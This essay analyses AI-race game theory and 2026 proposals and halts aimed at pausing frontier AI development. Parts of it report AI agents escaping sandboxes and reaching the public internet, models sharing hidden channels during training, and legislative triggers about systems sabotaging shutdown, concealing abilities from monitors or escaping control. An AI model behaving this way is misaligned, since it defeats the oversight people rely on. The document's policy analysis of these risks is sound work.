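Weeds compared her waiting firms to marathon runners who keep pace with one another and put off the sprint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks why the United States and China aren't doing the same with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every cognitive task a person can. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, assumes two equal rivals and a prize that goes almost entirely to whoever deploys first. Research time raises the chance π that the system is safe, though by less and less. If V is the prize, I the cost of deploying, S the follower's share and D the cost of ruin to each rival, they can expect:

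- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it drops out when a rival compares leading with following. Whatever the size of D, leading is better once the prize exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

But the leader makes a gain on average only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

With the costs from the game, a 90 percent chance that the system is safe, and no share for the follower, a rival would rather lead than follow once the prize is above about 22, but leading is profitable only above 100. (The figures differ slightly from the game's because Tan's leader collects the prize only if the system is safe.) Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where both sides race to deploy at an expected loss. If the cost of ruin doubles to 1,400, the bottom of the range stays the same and the top rises to about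 178.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first avoids the war it would have started. The damage from that war counts only against striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, Tan expects even a "warning shot", a serious but limited disaster, to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs.

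The race intensifies if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. A company that puts its own chance of causing disaster at 10 percent and its rival's at 15 percent would avoid an average loss of 35 by deploying first. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the company would deploy even without a prize.

Tan's main remedy is a private liability that only the leader bears. A developer would deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if the system had no independent safety certificate. Tan's formula sets the liability at twice D because ruin would hit both rivals. In the example, the liability is 1,400, which raises the threshold for leading to 178, the point at which leading benefits the two rivals combined. The formula counts only harm to the rivals, so the liability should be higher if a disaster would also harm the public.

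Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and regards the rule as a target for smaller disasters and a general direction for larger ones. But the deposit could be much smaller than the formula implies. In the formula, the developer loses the money only if the system fails, which happens a tenth of the time, whereas Tan describes the developer losing it for any uncertified deployment, even if nothing goes wrong. Losing 140 for certain would deter a developer as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,400.

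### What the cancellation takes for granted

Tan compares leading only with following, which assumes that somebody will deploy. If the rival would otherwise wait, a company that also waits faces no disaster, so D counts in full against leading. With a prize of 90, for instance, a lone leader would lose 9 on average but would lose nothing by waiting. A company in the suicide region would therefore wait if it trusted its rival to wait.

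In 2025, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that mutual restraint is stable when the potential harm outweighs the advantage of moving first. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, likewise argues that self-interest can lead countries to prefer a moratorium. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the moment before a race begins, whereas in the AGI race the rival is already accelerating. Tan may be right, but then the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, and a warning shot or an agreement could change those expectations.

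Tan presents the model as an extension of real options theory, but it compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves calculating the value of waiting to later research.

The cancellation also requires that a company's own deployment not add to the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster in the game is 10 percent if one company deploys but 15 percent if both do. A company whose rival deploys now gets −75 by racing and −70 by holding back. The shared loss of 70 still cancels, but racing adds 35 to the company's own expected loss, more than the 30 it gains. The size of the disaster also matters again, because both companies would race if the loss from it were below 600.

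This doesn't make both companies wait, because deploying alone is still worth 10. One company deploys while the other waits, and together they lose 60 instead of 150. Each would rather be the one that deploys, and if each expects the other to wait, both deploy. Mutual waiting is stable only if deploying alone is also a losing choice, which in this game requires a chance of disaster above 11.4 percent.

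How much risk a second deployment adds depends on where the danger comes from. If both systems share a flaw, the second may add little. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. Racing can also increase the danger by leaving less time for safety research.

### Two rivals who can slow down

In 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two papers on firms whose own development adds to the risk. One of them, *Racing to Ruin*, models two firms that each choose when to stop for good, with the risk lasting until both have stopped. When the risk is low compared with the profits from continuing, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were asked whether they would favour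 a pause if all their competitors paused, and both gave answers that fit this pattern.

If firms find out quickly that a rival has stopped, the race ends in finite time under fairly mild conditions. If they find out slowly, they can end up racing until disaster. If each firm thinks its rival will very likely never stop, racing until disaster is the only outcome.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that firms can develop. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, there is a constant risk of disaster λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the outcome for two evenly matched firms depends on how large λ is:

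- Below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint can't hold.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can sustain itself.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can hold and constant racing can't.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A risk of 0.3 would rule out lasting restraint when g is ½ and constant racing when g is 0.9. But if safety research has fallen too far behind, the firms keep racing even when restraint could have held earlier, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

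Both papers weaken Tan's conclusion that greater danger deters nobody. They vary how likely a disaster is, while Tan varies how bad it would be, but the game shows that both matter once a company's own choice adds to the risk. The papers still support a narrower version of Tan's argument, that sensible companies can race towards a disaster they would all prefer to avoid.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives that version stronger support. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they all race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), is close to Tan's: a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". But the model also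 implies that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to a safer pace, so restraint by one firm isn't always wasted.

### What second place is worth

Tan's result also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes all. In the game with a 10 percent chance of disaster, a company that holds back might still get part of the 100 when its rival deploys alone. If its part is below 10, deploying is best whatever the rival does. Between 10 and 30, each company does best by copying the other, and above 30, waiting is best whatever the rival does. Tan reaches a similar conclusion and proposes a treaty that would share the winner's gains. In the suicide region example, guaranteeing the follower about 44 percent of the prize would raise the threshold for taking the lead to 178, as the liability does.

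So far, coming second hasn't shut AI companies out of the market. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, notes that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models in November 2025. Qi treats this as evidence of racing, but it also shows several companies staying close to the front. AGI might be different because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a company with better AI can use it to speed up its own research, which could turn a small lead into a lasting one. Companies that believe this will race even if it turns out to be wrong.

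*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the contest for the prize adds to the risk. It models three companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would extend the time to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4 percent. Removing the contest would close more than 90 percent of the gap between those two risks, or 69 percent of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

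The contest explains less of the gap if the calculation first makes the companies bear all the danger they create. Averaged over both orders, its share falls to 65 percent in one case and 44 percent in the other, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. Both shares are large, but in the second case the danger that companies don't bear explains more of the gap. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest to match the assumed speed, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

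### Compulsory delays and the rush to announce

Qi also compares ways regulators could respond to a race to release AI systems. In Qi's model, two firms develop systems that become better and safer with time, and the first to release takes 70 percent of the market. With no rule, both release at time 0.38, although society would do best if they waited until time 2.64.

Qi concludes that requiring developers to wait between announcing a model and releasing it would make matters worse. They would have to freeze the model during this review period, as drug companies do with their drugs, so they would compete to announce sooner. With a wait of 0.19, they would announce at time 0.19 and still release at time 0.38. The released model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

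Qi's formulas don't support this result. A wait that applies to both firms reduces the value of leading and following by the same proportion, so it drops out of the comparison, much as ruin does in Tan's model. The firms should still announce at 0.38, then release the same model 0.19 later. Quality would fall only if something else fixed the release date, such as a large customer awarding a contract on a particular day. Even then, a regulator can avoid the problem by letting developers keep working on the model during the review, since Qi notes that a delay then improves quality.

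The other remedies act on the race in different ways:

| Rule | Release time | Net benefit to society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the expected harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Binding commitments by both firms | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

Under a standard, a firm gains nothing by trying to release its model before it is good enough. Commitments do almost as well, provided each firm can detect and punish the other's broken promises. A tax makes each firm pay for the harm it causes but doesn't remove the reward for being first.

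Somebody has to write that standard, however, and Europe postponed its duties for high-risk AI because the technical standards weren't ready. Qi also assumes that a more developed model is always safer. But further development can make it both more capable and more dangerous, so a useful standard would have to measure safety separately from quality.

### What waiting needs from rivals

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone helps somewhat, because its rivals slow down too, though by less. A rule that binds all of them helps much more. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan predicts that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

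A government can impose the same limit on every company under its authority, which no single company can do. While it waits to do so, it shouldn't count on companies to restrain themselves. Racing between companies raises h, the harm people suffer during the wait, which makes waiting to regulate less valuable. Limiting foreign rivals would require a separate agreement and a way to verify compliance.

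Companies also have to find out quickly when a rival stops waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that develops in secret can build a lead before anyone responds, and at intermediate levels of risk, restraint breaks down if progress stays hidden for too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the period of secrecy by letting outside evaluators track the models that companies use internally. Without such information, a company can't tell whether rivals have met the conditions in its own safety policy.

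Suppose the chance of disaster in the game is 12 percent once anyone deploys. A company that deploys alone then loses 4 on average, so waiting is the best response to a rival that waits. But if the rival deploys, the company that waited ends up 30 worse off than if it had raced. It should therefore wait only if it is more than 88 percent sure that its rival will wait too. If an agreement guaranteed a company that waited 20 of the winner's prize, it would need to be only 29 percent sure that its rival will wait. But that guarantee might be very hard to enforce against a winner with AGI.

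## Building the power to pause AI without using it

A company would be more confident that its rivals were waiting if a government could halt all of them and check that they had stopped. For that, the government needs legal authority to order a halt, a way to verify it, a condition that triggers it, and someone responsible for deciding. Each takes money or political effort, and some take years, so a government that wants to be able to pause AI has to put these in place before an emergency. In July 2026, more than a thousand people who build AI for a living asked the US government to start building this capacity. Three halts took place that year without the capacity they wanted.

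### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 4 June, Anthropic called explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. It was the first company building the most capable models to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The version that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed the text. By one count, the signatories included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff.

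The signatories warn that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which doesn't require anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

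The statement leaves open what "pacing" would involve, what finding would trigger it and who would make that finding. This helped it attract signatories who disagree with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wants governments to be able to impose a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, at short notice. A colleague who posts as @viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop.

Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since people who doubt the worst predictions can still support preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, was more critical. He suspects the phrase "address emerging risks" makes the public think of models escaping from test environments, while many signatories have human extinction in mind. If he is right, the signatures show wide support for having the ability to pause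 AI but very little about when the signatories would use it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Five days before the statement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced a bill that does name a decision-maker. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text dated 13 July, would cover companies that operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover a laboratory that sells nothing, however powerful its internal models.

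Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to take these steps. The secretary would first have to find that one of four things had happened:

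- The system, or someone else, sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage.
- The system concealed an ability, intention or action from its monitors.
- The system escaped control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The July text is narrower because it lets the secretary act only after an incident. That works for dangers that cause a small incident before a large one. But the secretary couldn't act on a model that badly fails a safety test and hasn't yet hurt anyone, especially as the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face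 break-in would have counted as an incident, since it began in a test and ended in other companies' systems.

An order takes effect at once and stays in force during an appeal. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as denied if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also appeal to a federal appeals court. So once an order exists, the system stays off by default. Before that, the default favours the company, because it has 15 days to report an incident and the bill gives the secretary no deadline for deciding whether one has occurred.

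Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. For the smallest company the bill covers, that is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about 15 percent of its daily revenue, and it might prefer to pay that rather than take its main product offline. The attorney general could also sue, and a court order would probably matter more to a large company than the fine.

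The House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. It would still need the approval of both chambers and, in practice, of President Trump, who said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Trump can also dismiss the secretary who would hold the power. Any estimate of this option's value today should therefore assume that the secretary would be unlikely to use it.

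### Preparation that nobody should regret

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, gave the signatories a detailed answer. Two of its researchers, Fist and Khan, began by asking what "pacing" meant and whether the case for it held up in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. In its full reply, IFP found good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research, but much weaker evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous the result would be. It concluded that the government should prepare but shouldn't slow anything yet.

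IFP proposes a conditional commitment to pace AI progress. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers into safety work, or into spreading existing AI more widely. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. Like Karnofsky, IFP hopes that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule.

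IFP asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, to write the thresholds into guidelines. It doesn't propose figures for them or ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines. Crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of moving resources, which is closer to a review than to an action.

The rest of its 23 recommendations have to be low-regret. Each should target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and bring benefits or have few downsides even if automated research never becomes dangerous. None should penalise cautious companies and countries or create an apparatus that somebody could misuse. These recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, reporting of incidents inside companies, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Better defences are useful in any case and raise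 the level of AI capability at which a pause would become necessary.

This test is a sensible guide to spending under uncertainty, but it disfavors the power to pause. Unlike a testing institute, which is useful every day, legal authority to halt a company has little use outside an emergency, and it is the easiest part to abuse. None of the 23 recommendations would give anyone that authority.

### Four ways to slow a frontier company

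The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation", although preparing would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. It sets out four rules, roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. One way to enforce it is to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, so they keep their income but have none left for training. The group regards this as a stopgap because companies could still generate training data in advance and keep making their models more efficient.

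A looser rule might reserve at least 70 percent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Since auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share, and rivals could copy any improvements to models that came from it. The group assumes that some of this research would improve capabilities anyway, by as much as another 5 percent of computing power would. Companies would then have, in effect, up to a tenth of their computing power for improving capabilities. The restriction would also weaken as they grew. If a company's computing power increased 2.5 times a year, a tenth of it would match today's total in about two and a half years, so the government would have to keep measuring capabilities and adjusting the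 shares.

The group would also consider a lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The lag would restrain companies more if AI improved faster. If time horizons double every nine months, the best model a company could use for research would have half the time horizon of its newest one. If they double every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, it would have less than a fifth. People who expect slow progress should therefore expect the rule to restrain companies little. The rule would also give the public each new model before the company could use it to build the next one. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research.

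The most ambitious rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 percent a month. That figure comes from an example with the same numbers as Gan's model: three companies, 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent risk, in this case of an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks regulation could cut the risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent risk spread over three companies and 18 months is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

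The total risk under a limit of this kind depends on how long development takes. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a total of 42 percent in 18 months but 66 percent in three years. If the rule slowed them down, as it should, the monthly limit would have to fall too. The AI Futures Project still thinks a well-run version would be the best of the four, because it rewards companies for using safer methods as well as for going slower. But it depends on the assessors' judgement, so companies would lobby them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on a share of computing power is cruder but harder to manipulate.

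Unlike IFP, the group says when it would start. It would slow companies aggressively once they would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone run from 2027 to 2030. Some members would start now, and all would like to try a mild version, such as reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety. One of their reasons is that a government that waits for the milestone may never act. It might change its mind, or people might not agree that companies had reached the milestone until those companies had passed more dangerous ones.

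### Checking that everyone has stopped

Within one country, verification mostly depends on getting people inside the companies. The AI Futures Project would rely on resident auditors, protected whistleblowers and harsh penalties. IFP also thinks domestic enforcement may be possible today, through the threat of legal action, but it worries that limits on American companies alone would help Chinese ones. China now trails by four to eight months, but the AI Futures Project estimates that it would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

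A pause that binds both countries needs stronger evidence of compliance, but neither will let the other's inspectors read its companies' secrets. IFP describes several partial solutions. Meters outside the machines could record how much power a data centre draws, which gives a clue to whether it is training models or serving customers. Secure hardware in the chips could confirm certain facts about how their owner uses them. An AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

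A verifier could also re-run a random sample of jobs to check that they were what the owner declared. If a fraction f of the jobs break the agreement, checking n of them will catch at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one job in a hundred broke the rules, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching the owner. But checks can't reveal data centres that their owners never declared. To find those, IFP would use satellite images, records of chip sales and spies.

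None of these technologies is mature. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. IFP wants companies, charities and CAISI to form a consortium that would build test hardware, which might cost tens of millions of dollars, and hold a contest. Teams would run small clusters under mock treaties and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. Without better tools, a US-Chinese agreement would depend on mass inspections or on shutting down data centres, and "pacing" AI could become, in IFP's words, "a euphemism for pausing it".

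### Build first, or decide first

Supporters of building the power to pause before it is needed argue, as Winter and Bullock do about regulation, that a government that waits until the need is clear to prepare will be too late. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, gives the underlying reason in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: safety research takes time, so developers need to be able to hold back at each stage until it catches up. Preparing doesn't commit anyone to a pause, so people can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

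That last advantage is also what critics object to. If nobody has to say what would justify a pause, everyone can support the power and leave the decision to someone else. The proposals differ a good deal in how much they settle:

| | Authority to halt | Verification | Trigger | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not requested | Tools to be developed | None | Not stated |
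| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders | Audits and inspections | An incident that has already happened | The secretary of homeland security |
| IFP | Not requested | A consortium and contests | Thresholds for CAISI to write | Elected leaders, on CAISI's advice |
| AI Futures Project | Assumes federal power, perhaps with new laws | Auditors inside companies | AI that replaces all human coders | The federal government |

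A pause works only if all four parts do. Suppose authority, verification and the decision-maker each have a 90 percent chance of working in an emergency, while the trigger has a 20 percent chance of producing a timely decision. The pause then has a 15 percent chance of happening. Perfect verification would raise that to 16 percent, while a trigger that worked 40 percent of the time would raise it to 29 percent. Money should go to the weakest part, which differs between the pauses the two sides have in mind. Verification is so immature that building it first makes sense for an agreement with China. The main gaps for a halt of American companies are a trigger and clear legal authority, neither of which needs years of engineering.

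Other critics fear that officials could abuse the power. The Kill Switch Act's fourth kind of incident includes a system that disobeys its operator in any "high-stakes context". AI systems make mistakes in hospitals and banks, so an official looking for a reason to shut down a company's product could probably find one. The company could appeal, but its product would be off in the meantime. Winter and Bullock left emergency powers out of their plan because of this danger.

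But a government doesn't need a new law to misuse its power over AI. Nolan describes the Trump administration as using export controls to restrict and selectively release models over two months, with few rules and little transparency. The Kill Switch Act would at least require a stated finding and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court. However, it would limit abuse only if officials used it instead of the older powers, which the bill leaves in place.

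### The cost of calling too early

Even a well-designed power to pause AI can lose its value through bad timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that pausing too early, or calling for a pause in vain, weakens later calls for one. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* mentions the similar danger that a pause might end with people thinking its advocates had "cried wolf".

Whether this is a reason to hold back depends on how much credibility advocates would lose from a false alarm. Suppose a pause does 100 units of harm but prevents 1,000 if the danger is real, which is 15 percent likely this year and 50 percent likely next year. The expected net benefit is 50 for a pause this year, ignoring its effect on later decisions, and 400 for one next year. Governments are 80 percent likely to agree to next year's pause if nobody has raised a false alarm. If a needless pause now would cut that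 chance by 40 percentage points, the expected loss would be 136 (85% × 40% × 400), which is more than the 50 gained, so advocates should wait. If it would cut the chance by only 5 points, the expected loss would be 17, and they should pause now. Calling for a pause and being ignored is worse than either option, because advocates may lose credibility without getting the pause.

The AI Futures Project expects the opposite effect, that an early slowdown would set a precedent and teach officials how to manage the next one. Both effects are plausible. A small trial, such as reserving 5 percent of computing power for safety, would give officials most of the practice and embarrass few people if the danger turned out to be distant.

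### The halts of 2026

While this argument was going on, the US government and OpenAI stopped some AI work with the powers they already had.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June | OpenAI, announced 18 August | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What prompted it | Official concern about the models' capabilities | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold | An agent in training reached the public internet |
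| Who decided | The US government, through export controls | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What stopped | All access to both models | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
| What ended it | Not explained; access returned after several weeks | Two weeks of hardening and wider monitoring | OpenAI's confidence in the repair, after more attack tests |
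| What changed | Officials also made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers | Staff must pause a suspicious run unless they can clear it within 30 minutes | Frontier training has no live internet access |

The June case is the only one in which a government forced a company to stop, and the least documented. Nolan reports the suspension but doesn't name the official who ordered it or the test that the models had failed. The case shows that Washington can quickly take a leading model out of use. But the suspension didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, so it was not the kind of pause that the July signatories had in mind.

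Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then let jobs restart one at a time as it cleared them. Its main pause, on reinforcement learning, lasted two weeks. The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier* points out that those two weeks were already over when OpenAI announced the pause in August, so nobody outside the company had been able to check the restart against a condition set in advance. The largest planned training run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold at the time of the announcement. Sam Altman said the change would affect later releases and that OpenAI still expected "to ship great models soon". On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold.

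The monitoring rule that came out of this halt is a better option than most of the proposals for governments because it has a trigger, a named group to decide, a deadline, and a default that favours stopping. An automated system watches models at work and sends an alert when one seems to be breaking a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic and says Anthropic has built a similar tool. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company had needed something like this before July. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, its models had shared what amounted to a message board for months of training, and OpenAI noticed only after the break-in.

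The next failure came on 20 September, when an agent that should have seen only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and about five days later it extended the halt to all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This time it announced the condition for restarting during the pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would first confirm that the gap was closed, then attack the system again to look for others. OpenAI still decided for itself whether it had done enough. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that under the current rules, a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

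Each of OpenAI's halts was triggered by an event that nobody could dispute, and the people who had to act controlled the machines. A government deciding whether automated research has become too fast would have neither advantage. OpenAI's halts also applied only to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

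In their proposal for shared limits, Altman and Brockman also say that OpenAI's pauses hurt its competitive position. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they would like the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, and OpenAI has published its models' scores for predicting text as a possible common measure of progress.

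## AI pauses that do not end, or end badly

Any pause comes with an option to resume, and whoever holds that option can fail to use it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 ended within weeks because the company had stopped its own work and wanted to start again. A government that halts a whole industry may not feel the same urgency.

Suppose society loses benefits worth 5 for each month of a pause, and six months of safety work during the pause prevents harm worth 100. If the pause ends when that work is done, its net benefit is 70. But suppose officials then have a one-in-ten chance of agreeing to restart at the end of each month. The pause lasts ten months longer on average, and its expected net benefit falls to 20. If the chance is one in twenty, the pause lasts twenty months longer on average and produces an expected net loss of 30, even though the safety work still prevents the same harm.

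Officials may well hesitate to end a pause. The public will blame them if they let development restart and a disaster follows, but patients who miss out on an earlier cure because of the delay will probably never know it. This hesitation keeps companies stopped, whereas hesitation over a new rule leaves them free to carry on.

### How a temporary halt could last for decades

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that campaigners who ask for a short pause could end up with a very long one. He saw a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI by law in a way that met two conditions:

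- The restrictions would hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years beyond what would have happened without regulation.
- They would have no fixed, predictable end date, though they might not last for ever.

He used "advanced AI" to mean systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. His estimate is a personal judgement with a wide range.

Barnett described three ways an AI pause could last indefinitely. Governments could pass an open-ended ban, extend a temporary one, or set requirements so strict that hardly anyone could meet them. Germany extended a temporary ban after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium became part of a plan to close all its reactors, the last of which shut in 2023. Barnett thought American regulators had come close to the third route with nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990.

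Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many supporters of a pause worry most about a model that hides its aims even from careful examiners, so a clean test result wouldn't reassure them. Barnett doubted that companies could prove a model safe within decades if they had to do so before releasing it. Adner and Levinthal's point about failing projects applies in reverse, because however many tests a model passes, the next one might still reveal a danger.

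Restarting also becomes more frightening the longer a pause lasts. Chips and methods keep improving in the meantime, so each extension adds to the jump in capability that would come when the pause ends. A government that fears this jump has a reason to extend the pause again.

Enforcement would get harder too. Barnett thought human-level AI might eventually need only about $1 million of computing power at 2023 prices, so inspectors who began with a few large data centres would later have to watch almost everyone. He compared the problem to tax havens, which persist because countries gain from being one, and thought a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. He concluded that a pause would probably need a global police state to last more than a few decades. He would have accepted even that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence came close to showing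 it was.

The enforcement argument partly undercuts Barnett's estimate, since a ban that is so hard to enforce may collapse before it becomes permanent. He acknowledged that readers could take the argument as a reason to think a long pause is infeasible or as a warning about its downsides. Both readings count against asking for a long pause, but only the second involves a pause that never ends.

### A ban until somebody shows that AI is safe

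Some supporters of a pause reply that they intend the ban to be indefinite. They want it to last until developers can show that a system is safe, with limits remaining on any system that developers can't show is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty with no end date, though they seem to want humanity to build such an AI eventually.

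Some AI bans stay in place until a condition is met. If such a ban continues because nobody has met the condition, it is working as its supporters intended. But somebody has to be able to meet the condition. Requiring proof of safety makes the ban permanent, whatever researchers learn. The ban can end if the condition is instead an independent estimate that the risk is below, say, 1 percent, although nobody can say when.

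### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point could justify delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. That calculation counted all the people who might live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people already alive, and concludes that long delays are seldom worthwhile.

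On this view, people die during a pause whom superintelligence might have saved, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Launching it today would then give people a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

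If safety research reduces that chance over time, the best number of years to wait is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is below one, it is best not to wait at all. With a risk of 50 percent today, the formula gives:

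| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

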